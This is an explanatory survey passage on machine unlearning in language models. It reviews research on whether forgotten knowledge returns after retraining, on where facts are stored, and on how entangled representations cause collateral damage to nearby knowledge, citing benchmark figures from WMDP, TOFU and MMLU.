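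The moderate version had also lowered accuracy on text the model was meant to keep, from 65.5% to 6.2%. Retraining restored it to 65.0% without using that text, so the model had evidently kept that knowledge throughout. Xu, Yue and colleagues explain that a small change in the weights, especially near the output, can ruin a model's answers while leaving its internal representations largely intact. The aggressive version had changed the representations throughout the network, which made the loss permanent but also destroyed everything else.

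### Attempts at more durable unlearning

Developers want forgetting that is permanent and leaves other knowledge intact. Xu, Yue and colleagues did not find this in their main experiments, where retraining on even a tenth of the forgotten material was enough to restore performance. They report one seemingly irreversible case, using a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forgotten text fell from 78.9% to 27.8% and recovered only to 31.5% after retraining on unrelated data. But that is a much weaker test than retraining on the forgotten material, and the model's accuracy on text it was meant to keep had fallen by 14 points.

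Xiao and colleagues tried to make the unlearning loss act on the minor directions, where changes last longer. They call this minor component unlearning (MCU). They combined it with an earlier technique called CIR, which removes the major directions from each update to the weights, and applied both to RMU and to MLP Breaking, a method that makes the outputs of feed-forward blocks unlike their old ones. They then ran Deeb and Roger's test on computer-security questions from WMDP. The scores are percentages, and guessing gives 25%:

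| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on other facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

After unlearning alone, RMU and the best combination look about equally good. After retraining, RMU's model regains nearly all of its original score, while the best combination's model scores less than seven points above chance and has lost hardly anything on MMLU. Most of the improvement over plain MLP Breaking comes from CIR, and MCU helped little without it. This is progress, but the experiment cannot show that the knowledge is gone, since a different kind of retraining might recover more. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) similarly argue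 that unlearning is damaging and easy to reverse because existing methods target representations that are also used for the knowledge to be kept and that fine-tuning readily restores.

Siddiqui and colleagues found that the distance between a model's original and unlearned weights predicts how well forgetting lasts. They used this finding to design a new class of methods that resisted relearning better than earlier ones.

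Lee and colleagues replace the old weights more thoroughly. They first suppress the knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method, then train a new, randomly initialized network to imitate the suppressed model, which is called distillation. The new network learns only from the suppressed model's outputs, which no longer show the unwanted knowledge, so it picks up little of it. In their tests on Korean and arithmetic, the new networks relearned far more slowly than the suppressed ones, and in some cases about as slowly as models that had never learned the material.

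Distilling into a new network takes a great deal of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one partially:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old network to discard. Distillation then repairs the damage. More damage made the forgetting more durable but took more computation to repair. At its strongest, the method matched retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

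The results were weaker on a realistic target. On Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google with 2 billion parameters, the method slowed the return of WMDP knowledge but lowered the MMLU score by almost 5 points on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suggest that they did too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training used. A developer could distill on far more text, but the compute needed would then approach that of training the model again.

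## Whether a piece of knowledge has a place in the network

Unlearning often leaves knowledge in the weights because it can stop a model from showing the knowledge without changing the weights that hold it. Localization is the degree to which a piece of knowledge sits in an identifiable part of the network. If localization is high, a developer might be able to find that part and remove the knowledge by changing only the weights there. Researchers have tested this idea mainly on harmless facts, such as which city a landmark is in, and their results seem to conflict.

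### Attention and feed-forward layers

Each layer of a language model has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. The feed-forward part then processes each token by itself. Both add their output to the token's hidden state, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write as

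$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the contribution from attention, and $m$ is the contribution from the feed-forward part. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model predicts the next word from the hidden state of "downtown". Any information about the Space Needle has to reach that token through attention.

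Many researchers describe the feed-forward part as a store that matches a pattern and returns content. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, credit the idea to Geva and colleagues and write the output as

$$M = f(W_K x)\,W_V = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

where $x$ is the incoming hidden state. Each row of $W_K$ is a pattern, and $m_i$ reflects how well $x$ matches the $i$-th one. The layer then adds the matching content, the value vector $v_i$, in proportion to $m_i$. One row might match the hidden state for "Space Needle" and have a value vector that makes "Seattle" more likely.

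Meng and colleagues treat the full set of match scores as one key and the content as a weighted sum of many value vectors. On this view, a fact would be in that layer, but no single row would hold it, and the same rows would help to produce other facts. If every fact had its own row instead, a developer could delete a fact by setting a single value vector to zero.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing to find which hidden states matter when a model recalls a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give an example with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The procedure has three steps:

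1. Run the model normally and record every hidden state. In the example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%.
2. Run it again, adding random noise to the vectors that represent "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The model can no longer tell which landmark the sentence is about, and the probability falls to 0.1%.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but replace one hidden state with its recorded version and let the model finish the computation. Do this for each token and layer in turn.

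The effect of a hidden state is the probability of "Seattle" with that state restored, minus the probability in the noisy run. The hidden state of "city" in an early layer should have almost no effect, because information about the landmark has not reached that token yet. A large effect means the later layers can produce the answer from the restored state even though the name at the input is still scrambled. Researchers often restore several neighboring layers together, as Hase and colleagues did in this example.

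Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one hidden state, at layer 15 on the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring only the feed-forward contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject once its name is complete, and that attention later copies those facts to the end of the prompt.

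Tracing finds the hidden states that carry a fact while the model runs, which is only indirect evidence about the weights that store it. Meng and colleagues therefore also edited the weights with a method called ROME, which changes one feed-forward matrix so that the key for "Space Needle" returns "Paris". On a standard set of 10,000 facts, edited models gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer achieved 99.6%, so a successful edit doesn't by itself show where the fact is stored.

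### Where tracing points and where editing works

Hase and colleagues tested whether editing a fact works best at the layer where tracing locates it. They took 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J knew, traced each one, and tried editing it at nine layers. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

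One reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success and other kinds of edit. The kind most relevant to unlearning was erasure, in which they trained the model to give the true answer a low probability. Across all the kinds of edit, tracing explained at most 3.2% more of the variation than the choice of layer did.

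They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, since the hidden state accumulates information as it passes through the network. If so, an edit can change the answer without altering the place where the model stores the fact.

### Redundancy

A network is redundant for a fact if several parts can each supply it, so that others take over when someone removes one. Because layers add their contributions together, this could easily happen. Suppose that two layers each add 5 to the score of "Seattle" relative to "Portland", the only other candidate. The probability of "Seattle" is then

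$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10}} \approx 0.99995$$

Removing one layer's contribution lowers the answer's probability only to $1/(1+e^{-5})$, or about 0.993. Removing both lowers it to one half. Causal tracing would identify both layers, because restoring either one is enough to recover the answer. But a developer who removed only one layer's contribution would barely lower the probability, so deletion has to deal with every part of the network that could supply the answer.

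It is less clear how much redundancy real models have. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well, and Hase and colleagues propose that many layers could store it but only some do. The two teams cite conflicting evidence on whether layers are interchangeable. Meng and colleagues cite a finding that reordering layers makes little difference, while Hase and colleagues cite one that reordering badly damages the model. Even if many layers could store a fact, they do not necessarily hold spare copies of it.

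### Unlearning in a known location

Lee and colleagues tested whether knowing where knowledge is stored helps with unlearning it. They first tried three existing methods of ranking value vectors by their relevance to the TOFU authors that a model had to forget. They applied NPO to the top 10% of vectors from each ranking and scored the trade-off between forgetting and retention, with higher scores being better. On Llama 3.1 8B, the three methods scored 0.491, 0.522 and 0.525, while a random 10% of the vectors scored 0.529. On OLMo 2 7B, the best of the three scored 0.542 and the random selection scored 0.582.

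These methods may simply have picked the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues next put the knowledge in a location they knew. They fine-tuned a model on the authors to be kept, then taught it the remaining authors while updating only a random 10% of its value vectors. Finally, they unlearned those authors by changing either the same vectors or a different 10%. The scores were:

| Method | Llama, same vectors | Llama, different vectors | OLMo, same vectors | OLMo, different vectors |
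|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| Preference optimization with replacement answers | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Changing the vectors that held the knowledge gave the better score in only four of the eight comparisons, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning may not depend on changing any particular set of weights.

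That conclusion holds if "effective" refers to the model's answers, but it can't hold if it refers to deletion. When Lee and colleagues changed the different vectors, they left the ones that had learned the forgotten authors unchanged, so the weights still held everything they had learned about those authors. The scores measured only the models' answers. Retraining might have brought that knowledge back, as it brought back the birthdays that Deeb and Roger hid in half of a model's layers.

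In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in knowledge that models had learned naturally. They identified value vectors that encode particular concepts and found that existing unlearning methods barely changed them. Disabling the vectors directly did remove the associated knowledge.

### Targeting the lookup stage

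Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found that whether an edited fact comes back depends on which part of the network was edited. They divide the recall of a fact, such as an athlete's sport, into two stages. In the lookup stage, feed-forward layers add the sport to the hidden states of the athlete's name. In the extraction stage, later parts of the network turn that information into an answer. Causal tracing ranks parts of the network by their effect on the answer, and Guo and colleagues argue that this favors the extraction stage. If an edit disrupts only extraction, the sport remains in the hidden states, and a differently worded question may still retrieve it.

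To find the lookup layers, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the hidden states after each layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only those layers so that the model gave the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they made the same change in parts of the model selected by causal tracing, with an equal number of trainable weights. They ran the experiment on three models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

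As in Deeb and Roger's test, they retrained each model on the true sports of half the athletes and asked about the other half. The retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Classifiers could still identify the original sport with almost perfect accuracy from the early hidden states of the models edited using causal tracing. The models with edited lookup layers were also much more likely to give the new answer to multiple-choice questions, a format the editing had not used.

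The evidence on relearning comes from a single task with few athletes and only three possible sports, so lucky guesses make the percentages hard to interpret. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player, retraining on half of the players revealed the answer for the rest. On a more varied set of facts, retraining recovered nothing regardless of where they had made the edits, so the test could not distinguish between locations.

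Still, these results are compatible with those of Hase and Lee. Guo and colleagues agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing. Lee and colleagues measured the models' answers and scattered the knowledge at random through the network, so their "correct" vectors did not form a lookup stage.

Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, found a similar division between forming an answer and reading it out. In a TOFU experiment, they compared a model trained on all the authors with one trained without the authors to be forgotten. They copied a single hidden state from the first model into the second as it answered. This raised the second model's accuracy on the answer tokens for those authors from 61% to 100%, so its later layers could read out facts it had never learned. The layer at which this began to work varied widely between inputs, which is a problem for methods like RMU that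 target one layer for the whole forget set. Choosing the layer separately for each input gave better results in most of their tests.

### Measuring whether unlearning finds the right weights

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, put knowledge in known weights and also tested whether it returned after unlearning. They further pretrained two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Text about a group could change only the randomly scattered 5% of eligible weights assigned to that group, while ordinary text could change any weight. The unlearning methods then had to remove the details of people in three groups and keep those in the other three.

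The researchers measured precision as the probability that a random weight from the forgotten groups' regions showed more sign of targeted change than a random weight from elsewhere. A method that changes weights indiscriminately scores 0.5, and a perfectly precise one scores 1. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, an NPO variant called SimNPO, scored 0.515. It made the model forget nearly as well as a method that was given the correct regions. The method given the regions scored 0.915, as expected, since it could change only the weights in them. It used gradient ascent with a retain term, so its advantage came from where it changed weights rather than from a more sophisticated loss.

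To test whether the forgotten details would resurface, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on questions about other people, then made 200 attempts to extract the details. The method that was given the correct weights protected email addresses best. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which try to locate knowledge before changing it, left many addresses recoverable. For numerical details, however, SimNPO was as resistant as the method with the correct weights. Numbers are harder to guess than email addresses, so they should be the clearer test of whether something remains. A more thorough attempt at recovery might have shown a difference between the two methods, but so far knowing the correct weights has a clear benefit only for some kinds of detail.

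Some people's email addresses were also harder to remove than others. The larger model tended to leak the same addresses after SimNPO as after the method with the correct weights, though it leaked few. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues argue that such differences in difficulty depend partly on the pathways through which a model forms its predictions.

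Ordinary training does not assign each person's details to a fixed set of weights. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories may not be very localized in ordinary models, and they suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training.

### Beyond single facts

Most of these experiments concern facts with short answers. The results may not apply to hazardous knowledge, which can span a whole field, or to a model's habits, such as using abusive language. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) found that a loss designed for hazardous knowledge reduced abusive language by only 2–3%, while a loss that acted on several layers at different depths reduced it by 6–24%.

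Finding everything a model knows about virology would require a much fuller account of how the model works. Anthropic's interpretability team long sought such an account by breaking models into components and describing how they interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has since shifted its priorities substantially toward work likely to help with safety within 18 months, partly because current models need closer monitoring. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

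*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) summarizes work by the company Goodfire, which found that individual units in feed-forward layers are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. In one test, switching off the weakest 92% of the units' activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that a model uses relatively few units at a time, but it may also use those units for many other subjects. A developer who knew exactly where a fact was stored would still need to know what else depended on the same weights. Wybitul and colleagues treat this overlap as a separate property, entanglement.

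## Hazardous and benign knowledge in shared representations

Hazardous and benign knowledge overlap in subject matter, and removing one can damage the other. The amount of damage depends on how the network has arranged its knowledge, because an unlearning method changes the network's weights. Entanglement is the degree to which two domains of knowledge share structure in the network. Wybitul and colleagues include shared representations, processing pathways and parameters in the term.

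### Overlap in subjects, representations and parameters

Two domains overlap in a model's representations if texts about them produce hidden states that lie close together or vary along similar directions. They overlap in its parameters if the same weights help process both. Domains that share subject matter do not necessarily overlap in either way.

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, measured how much concepts overlap inside Stable Diffusion 1.4, a program that generates images from text. For each concept, they recorded the network's internal activations on many prompts and estimated what fraction lay close to the activations for related concepts. The fraction was 81% for "horse", which had seven related concepts, including "donkey" and "foal", but 27% for "castle", which had six, including "fortress" and "palace". A concept can therefore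 have several related concepts and still be fairly separate from them inside the network.

Unrelated subjects can also share neurons, the individual units of a layer. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe how many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. Features that share neurons can still have separate directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons. Text in French sets both to 1, while a mention of a dog sets the first to 1 and the second to −1. Both neurons respond to both features, so the weights that feed them serve both features, and deleting either neuron would damage both. But the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so removing only the (1, 1) component would erase the signal for French and leave the one for dogs unchanged.

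The reverse can also happen, where two facts have separate rows in a feed-forward layer's lookup table, and so separate parameters, but those rows add vectors to the hidden state that point in nearly the same direction. Setting one fact's row to zero would leave the other fact intact, but teaching later layers to ignore the shared direction would damage both. Which kind of overlap matters therefore depends partly on whether an unlearning method targets particular weights or, like RMU, the hidden states.

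### Superposition

A hidden state made of 1,000 numbers has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model probably has to keep track of many more than 1,000 things. Elhage and colleagues describe a hidden state $h$ as a sum of features:

$$h = \sum_i f_i w_i$$

A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French. Here $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present, and $w_i$ is the direction that represents it. If there are more features than dimensions, some of the directions must overlap. This is called superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that some procedure can still recover each feature with little error.

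Even a single number can represent two features if one raises it and the other lowers it. A positive value then indicates the first feature, a negative value the second, and zero neither. This fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each feature appears independently in 1% of texts, both appear in one text in 10,000.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition causes less interference when features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together. Much of a language model's knowledge is rarely relevant to the text it is processing.

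In spaces with many dimensions, overlaps can be slight, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how far their results from toy networks extend to real ones. Researchers know the features of a toy network they build, but they usually don't know those of a trained language model. Shi and colleagues review many ways in which attempts to recover these features go wrong.

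### What it costs to remove a direction

Consider a network whose hidden states have two dimensions, and which represents Scottish history by the direction $u = (1, 0)$. It represents Norse history at an angle of 30 degrees to $u$, Scottish geography at 60 degrees, and bicycle gears at 90 degrees. To remove Scottish history, a developer projects out $u$, which means subtracting from every hidden state its component along that direction. A feature with direction $w$ becomes

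$$w' = w - (w \cdot u)\,u$$

If $w$ and $u$ both have length 1 and the angle between them is $\theta$, the feature loses a share $\cos^2\theta$ of its squared length:

| Feature | Angle to the removed direction | Before | After | Squared length lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle gears | 90° | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | none |
| Scottish geography | 60° | (0.5, 0.87) | (0, 0.87) | one quarter |
| Norse history | 30° | (0.87, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | three quarters |

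Squared length is a sensible measure because a later layer can read a feature by comparing the hidden state with the feature's original direction. For Norse history, that comparison used to give 1 and now gives 0.25. In two dimensions, the three remaining features also now lie on one line, so a later layer that receives (0, 0.5) can't distinguish a strong signal for Norse history from a half-strength signal for bicycle gears.

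With more dimensions, the loss to each feature can be small even when the total is large. Suppose the directions of 10,000 features are spread as evenly as possible in 1,000 dimensions. A bound from Shi and colleagues implies that projecting out one feature removes as much squared length from the others, in total, as nine whole features contain. Each remaining feature loses only about 0.09% on average, which a network would probably tolerate. But a subject like virology is more than one feature, and by the same calculation, projecting out 100 independent directions would remove about 9% of the average remaining feature's squared length.

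Real unlearning methods do not usually project out directions, and fine-tuning can teach later layers to amplify a weakened signal, at least for knowledge that the retain set covers. Real features are also unlikely to be evenly spread. If related features lie closer together, as they did for most of the animals Wang and colleagues tested, the loss will be mainly in the subjects nearest the target.

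A developer who could identify the separate features might avoid some of this damage. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Marks and colleagues on a classifier that identified people's professions but had learned to rely on gender, because gender and profession matched perfectly in its training data. The team broke the classifier's internal states into estimated features. A person then reviewed the 67 that mattered most in one small model and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the group with the worst results rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, while switching off 55 features at random changed nothing. The experiment covers one narrow task, and the procedure suppresses information without deleting it because it leaves the weights unchanged.

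### Measuring entanglement

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, proposed a score based on the internal representation that a model gives each example. With $\mu_R$ and $\mu_F$ as the average representations of the retain set $R$ and the forget set $F$, and $\mu$ as the average of everything, the entanglement score is

$$\text{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\lVert\phi_i-\mu_R\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j \in F}\lVert\phi_j-\mu_F\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\lVert\mu_R-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_F-\mu\rVert^2\right)}$$

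where $\phi_i$ is the representation of example $i$. The top of the fraction is how widely each set spreads around its own average, and the bottom is how far apart the two averages are. For example, if the retain set lies at 0 and 2 on a line and the forget set at 4 and 6, the score is 0.5. Sliding the forget set back to 2 and 4 halves the distance between the averages and raises the score to 2.

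The score can be misleading when two sets have the same average. If the forget examples lie at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the retain examples at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the denominator is zero and the score is infinite. Yet projecting out the vertical direction would erase the differences among the forget examples and leave the retain examples unchanged. Measures that compare whole distributions, not only their averages and spread, would distinguish these two sets, so it helps to use several measures.

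Zhao and colleagues used image classifiers to test whether entanglement predicts how hard unlearning is. They kept each classifier fixed and chose forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium or high entanglement. On one standard collection of photographs, the average entanglement scores were 310, 1,077 and 1,612. They then measured how closely each unlearned classifier's accuracy on forgotten, retained and new images matched that of a classifier retrained without the forgotten images, and multiplied the three results into one score. Every unlearning method did worse when entanglement was high. Methods that train the classifier to give forgotten images wrong labels did especially badly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when a forgotten image and a retained one have similar representations, forcing a wrong label on the first also changes how the classifier treats the second.

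This evidence is correlational. The researchers chose different images for each forget set based on their distance from the average representation, so highly entangled images may also have differed in other ways, such as how typical they were. Zhao and colleagues also found that strongly memorized examples were harder to unlearn. To separate the effect of entanglement from the choice of examples, an experiment has to keep the examples the same and change the model.

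### Six models with different degrees of separation

Wybitul and colleagues did this by training six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. About 3.7% of the tokens came from biology articles, which were the knowledge to forget. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed an adjacent group, and everything else was the knowledge to keep. The models differed in how much of their training used a technique that steers biology knowledge into a small group of parameters. One model was trained without it, one with it throughout, and the other four with it for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of training.

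The researchers checked that this had separated the domains. They took 1,024 passages for each comparison, averaged each passage's hidden states at the final layer, and compared the resulting groups of points in three ways. The first was a variance-based score that followed Zhao and colleagues. The second, maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much two distributions differ after a transformation that makes shape count as well as position. The third, sliced Wasserstein distance, measures how far one group of points would have to move to match the other, averaged over many one-dimensional projections. On all three measures, biology moved further from the other domains as the technique's share of training grew. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models fell into two clusters.

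The separation was not perfectly targeted. Biology articles moved away from articles on the adjacent topics of medicine, chemistry and the environment about two-thirds as much as they did from general articles. The adjacent and general articles also drifted apart, by a quarter to a third as much as biology and general articles did, even though the technique treated those two groups alike. Wybitul and colleagues suspect this happened because medical and chemical articles contain some biology.

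They then unlearned biology from all six models using weighted gradient ascent, weight-divergence regularization and RMU. The methods received no information about how the models had been trained. For each one, the researchers tried four to six settings with five random seeds, and plotted the rise in loss on retained text against the rise in loss on biology. They compared the models at the point where the biology loss had risen by 0.4, which means that the typical probability of the correct token had fallen by about a third. The figures below compare the cost of reaching that point in the most entangled model with the cost in the most separated ones:

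| Method | Cost to general knowledge | Cost to medicine, chemistry and environment |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times higher | About 4 times higher |
| Weight-divergence regularization | About 1.3 times higher, with overlapping error ranges | Higher, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | About 4 times higher | No clear order |

The evidence is strongest for weighted gradient ascent, where the six models' results split into the same two clusters as their entanglement scores. The fourfold difference under RMU is between two very small amounts of damage to general text, on a scale about a hundredth of that for weight divergence. The model that had used the technique for only 20% of its training also did not fit the pattern, because it did about as well under RMU as the well-separated models even though its domains were still entangled.

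Results for the adjacent subjects matter more in practice because these subjects are closest to the target and suffer more damage. None of the methods trained on adjacent articles, so none protected that knowledge directly. Because the results there are weaker, it is uncertain whether separation spares adjacent subjects under every method. For RMU, Wybitul and colleagues think the damage was too small for the experiment to establish an order.

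They also acknowledge that their training technique could not change entanglement without altering the models in other ways. The most obvious alternative explanation is localization. Biology may have been easier to remove from the separated models because it was concentrated in a few parameters, regardless of the angle between its representations and the rest. Earlier experiments make this less likely, since unlearning methods generally failed to find the right weights unless given their locations. But those experiments mostly scattered the knowledge at random, while this technique assigned it whole units and attention heads. A stricter test would compare models in which biology is equally concentrated but its representations overlap with the rest to different degrees.

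The experiment also measured the models' predictions without a relearning test, so better separation may only have made the knowledge easier to suppress cleanly, without making it easier to remove. Still, the data and unlearning methods were the same for all six models, which avoids the main weakness of the earlier work.

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, further trained an already trained model with a loss that pulls together the representations of paraphrased forget examples and pushes them away from those of retain examples. In one test, they applied this loss for five passes through the data without an unlearning objective, then ran an ordinary unlearning method for ten. Compared with fifteen passes of ordinary unlearning on the TOFU benchmark, this raised an overall score for forgetting and retention from 0.734 to 0.771 with SimNPO and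 from 0.654 to 0.704 with NPO.

Separation seems to help here too, but the first stage alone roughly halved a measure of how much of the text to be forgotten the model would reproduce, from 0.890 to 0.434, so part of the forgetting was already done when the second stage began. In a separate test, applying the new loss during unlearning slowed the return of forgotten knowledge under two of three methods but did not prevent it.

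### A minimum amount of damage

If two concepts share representations, there may be a limit to what any unlearning method can achieve. Wang and colleagues proved such a limit for image generators, under certain assumptions. Let $\kappa$ be the fraction of a concept's activations that overlaps with those of other concepts. If the edited model must produce the concept with probability at most $\varepsilon$ on every prompt, then the average movement $\gamma$ in the activations for other concepts satisfies

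$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the model's output can change as its activations change. The idea is that a prompt that used to produce a horse can stop doing so only if its activations move a certain distance. Where the horse's activations overlap with the donkey's, they take the donkey's with them. With $L = 1$ and complete removal, the minimum movement is 0.81 for the horse and 0.27 for the castle.

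Tests of thirteen removal methods were consistent with this. Averaged over five concepts, indirect prompts such as "a jockey at a racetrack" almost never brought the concept back after STEREO, the most thorough method, but STEREO scored only 18.0 for preserving related concepts. A gentler method scored 85.1, but the concept came back on 24.5% of indirect prompts. STEREO's preservation score was 32.0 for the castle and 1.8 for the dog, the most entangled of the five concepts.

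The theorem sets a minimum on how far the activations must move, but a picture of a donkey might still come out right after some movement. It also takes the original network's overlap as given, though training could reduce that overlap first. Its numbers do not carry over to language models, which have different architectures and can describe a concept in many more ways than a picture can show it. Still, the theorem gives a reason to doubt that a better unlearning loss alone will remove the trade-off.

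### Losses that standard benchmarks miss

RMU barely lowered Zephyr-7B's average MMLU score, but the model did much worse on ordinary virology. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for other losses in the same unlearned model that the average does not reveal. They call a benign question a knowledge hole if the original model answers it well, the unlearned model answers it badly, and the forget set does not contain the answer.

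In one test, researchers took keywords from 200 biology passages in the forget data and had a language model write 1,000 harmless questions around them. A filter removed invalid questions and any answerable from the forget data, leaving 105. Another language model then graded the original and unlearned models' answers from 1 to 10. The average grade fell from 7.8 before unlearning to 4.5 after. The lowest grade, which usually meant an incomplete answer or gibberish, went to 45.7% of the unlearned model's answers and none of the original model's. For example, the unlearned model failed on a general question about how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry.

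The much larger figure of 98.7% in the study's abstract comes from a search for failures. Ko and colleagues trained a model to write questions, rewarding it when the unlearned model gave a bad answer. They collected the 1,627 questions that had earned the maximum reward, filtered them to 359 and selected 75 varied ones. The unlearned model received the lowest grade on 74 of the 75, while the original model averaged 7.7. Because the researchers chose questions that the unlearned model had already failed, the 98.7% shows that a search can find many such failures, but it does not measure how much benign knowledge the model lost. The 45.7% is more informative about damage near the target, since the researchers wrote those questions without using the unlearned model.

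Ko and colleagues also tested three other methods on Mistral-7B, using 50 harmful examples about topics such as weapons and drugs. Their results are not directly comparable with those for RMU, but MMLU gave little warning of the damage in any of the four cases:

| Method | Nearby questions with the lowest grade | MMLU before → after |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 45.7% | 58.5 → 57.4 |
| NPO with a retain term | 31.7% | 53.5 → 53.6 |
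| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 75.2% | 53.5 → 51.6 |
| Gradient ascent with mismatched answers | 38.5% | 53.5 → 51.2 |

The test may understate what users lose. For RMU, the filter discarded almost 90% of the keyword questions. Ko and colleagues think this is because the forget data came from biomedical papers full of benign text, which contained many of the answers. They define losing those answers as part of the intended forgetting, but a user such as a nursing student may still need them.

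The researchers then tried to repair the model they had unlearned using gradient ascent with mismatched answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the questions it had failed raised the average grade on nearby questions from 3.5 to 7.5, but 10% of responses to the forgotten prompts became harmful again, and a new search still found many failures. Training the model to imitate the original model's answers to the same questions fixed more of the failures, but made 90% of responses to the forgotten prompts harmful. Adding the failed questions to the retain set and repeating the unlearning kept harmful responses at zero, but after three rounds a new search still found questions on which 91.7% of answers received the lowest grade. These repairs used small amounts of data and one unlearning method, so a larger retain set might work better.

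Other recent work also finds that unlearning does the most damage to knowledge close to the target. According to *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), the retained examples whose representations were closest to the forget set were damaged most, and training on those examples more often is one possible remedy. *RA²* (2026) describes models that still answer ordinary questions but become unstable when a harmless question mentions the removed subject. For example, a model that had unlearned Scottish history might explain bicycle gears well but fail when asked which gears suit the hills of Orkney. *PreUnlearn* (2026) proposes predicting, before unlearning begins, which knowledge is at risk, while a developer can still change the forget set.

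### How the training text presents the facts

Entanglement also depends on the text the model learned from. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on the same invented biographies but varied how the text presented the facts. They then used two methods to make the models forget some of the facts. One was gradient ascent. The other trained a copy of the model heavily on the facts to be forgotten, then subtracted the resulting weight change from the original model.

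They varied the strength of each method and summarized the trade-off between forgetting and retention as a single number. A value of 0.5 means a model loses the facts to be kept as quickly as the facts to be forgotten, and higher values are better. When each training text contained one fact, the values were generally around 0.6 or above.

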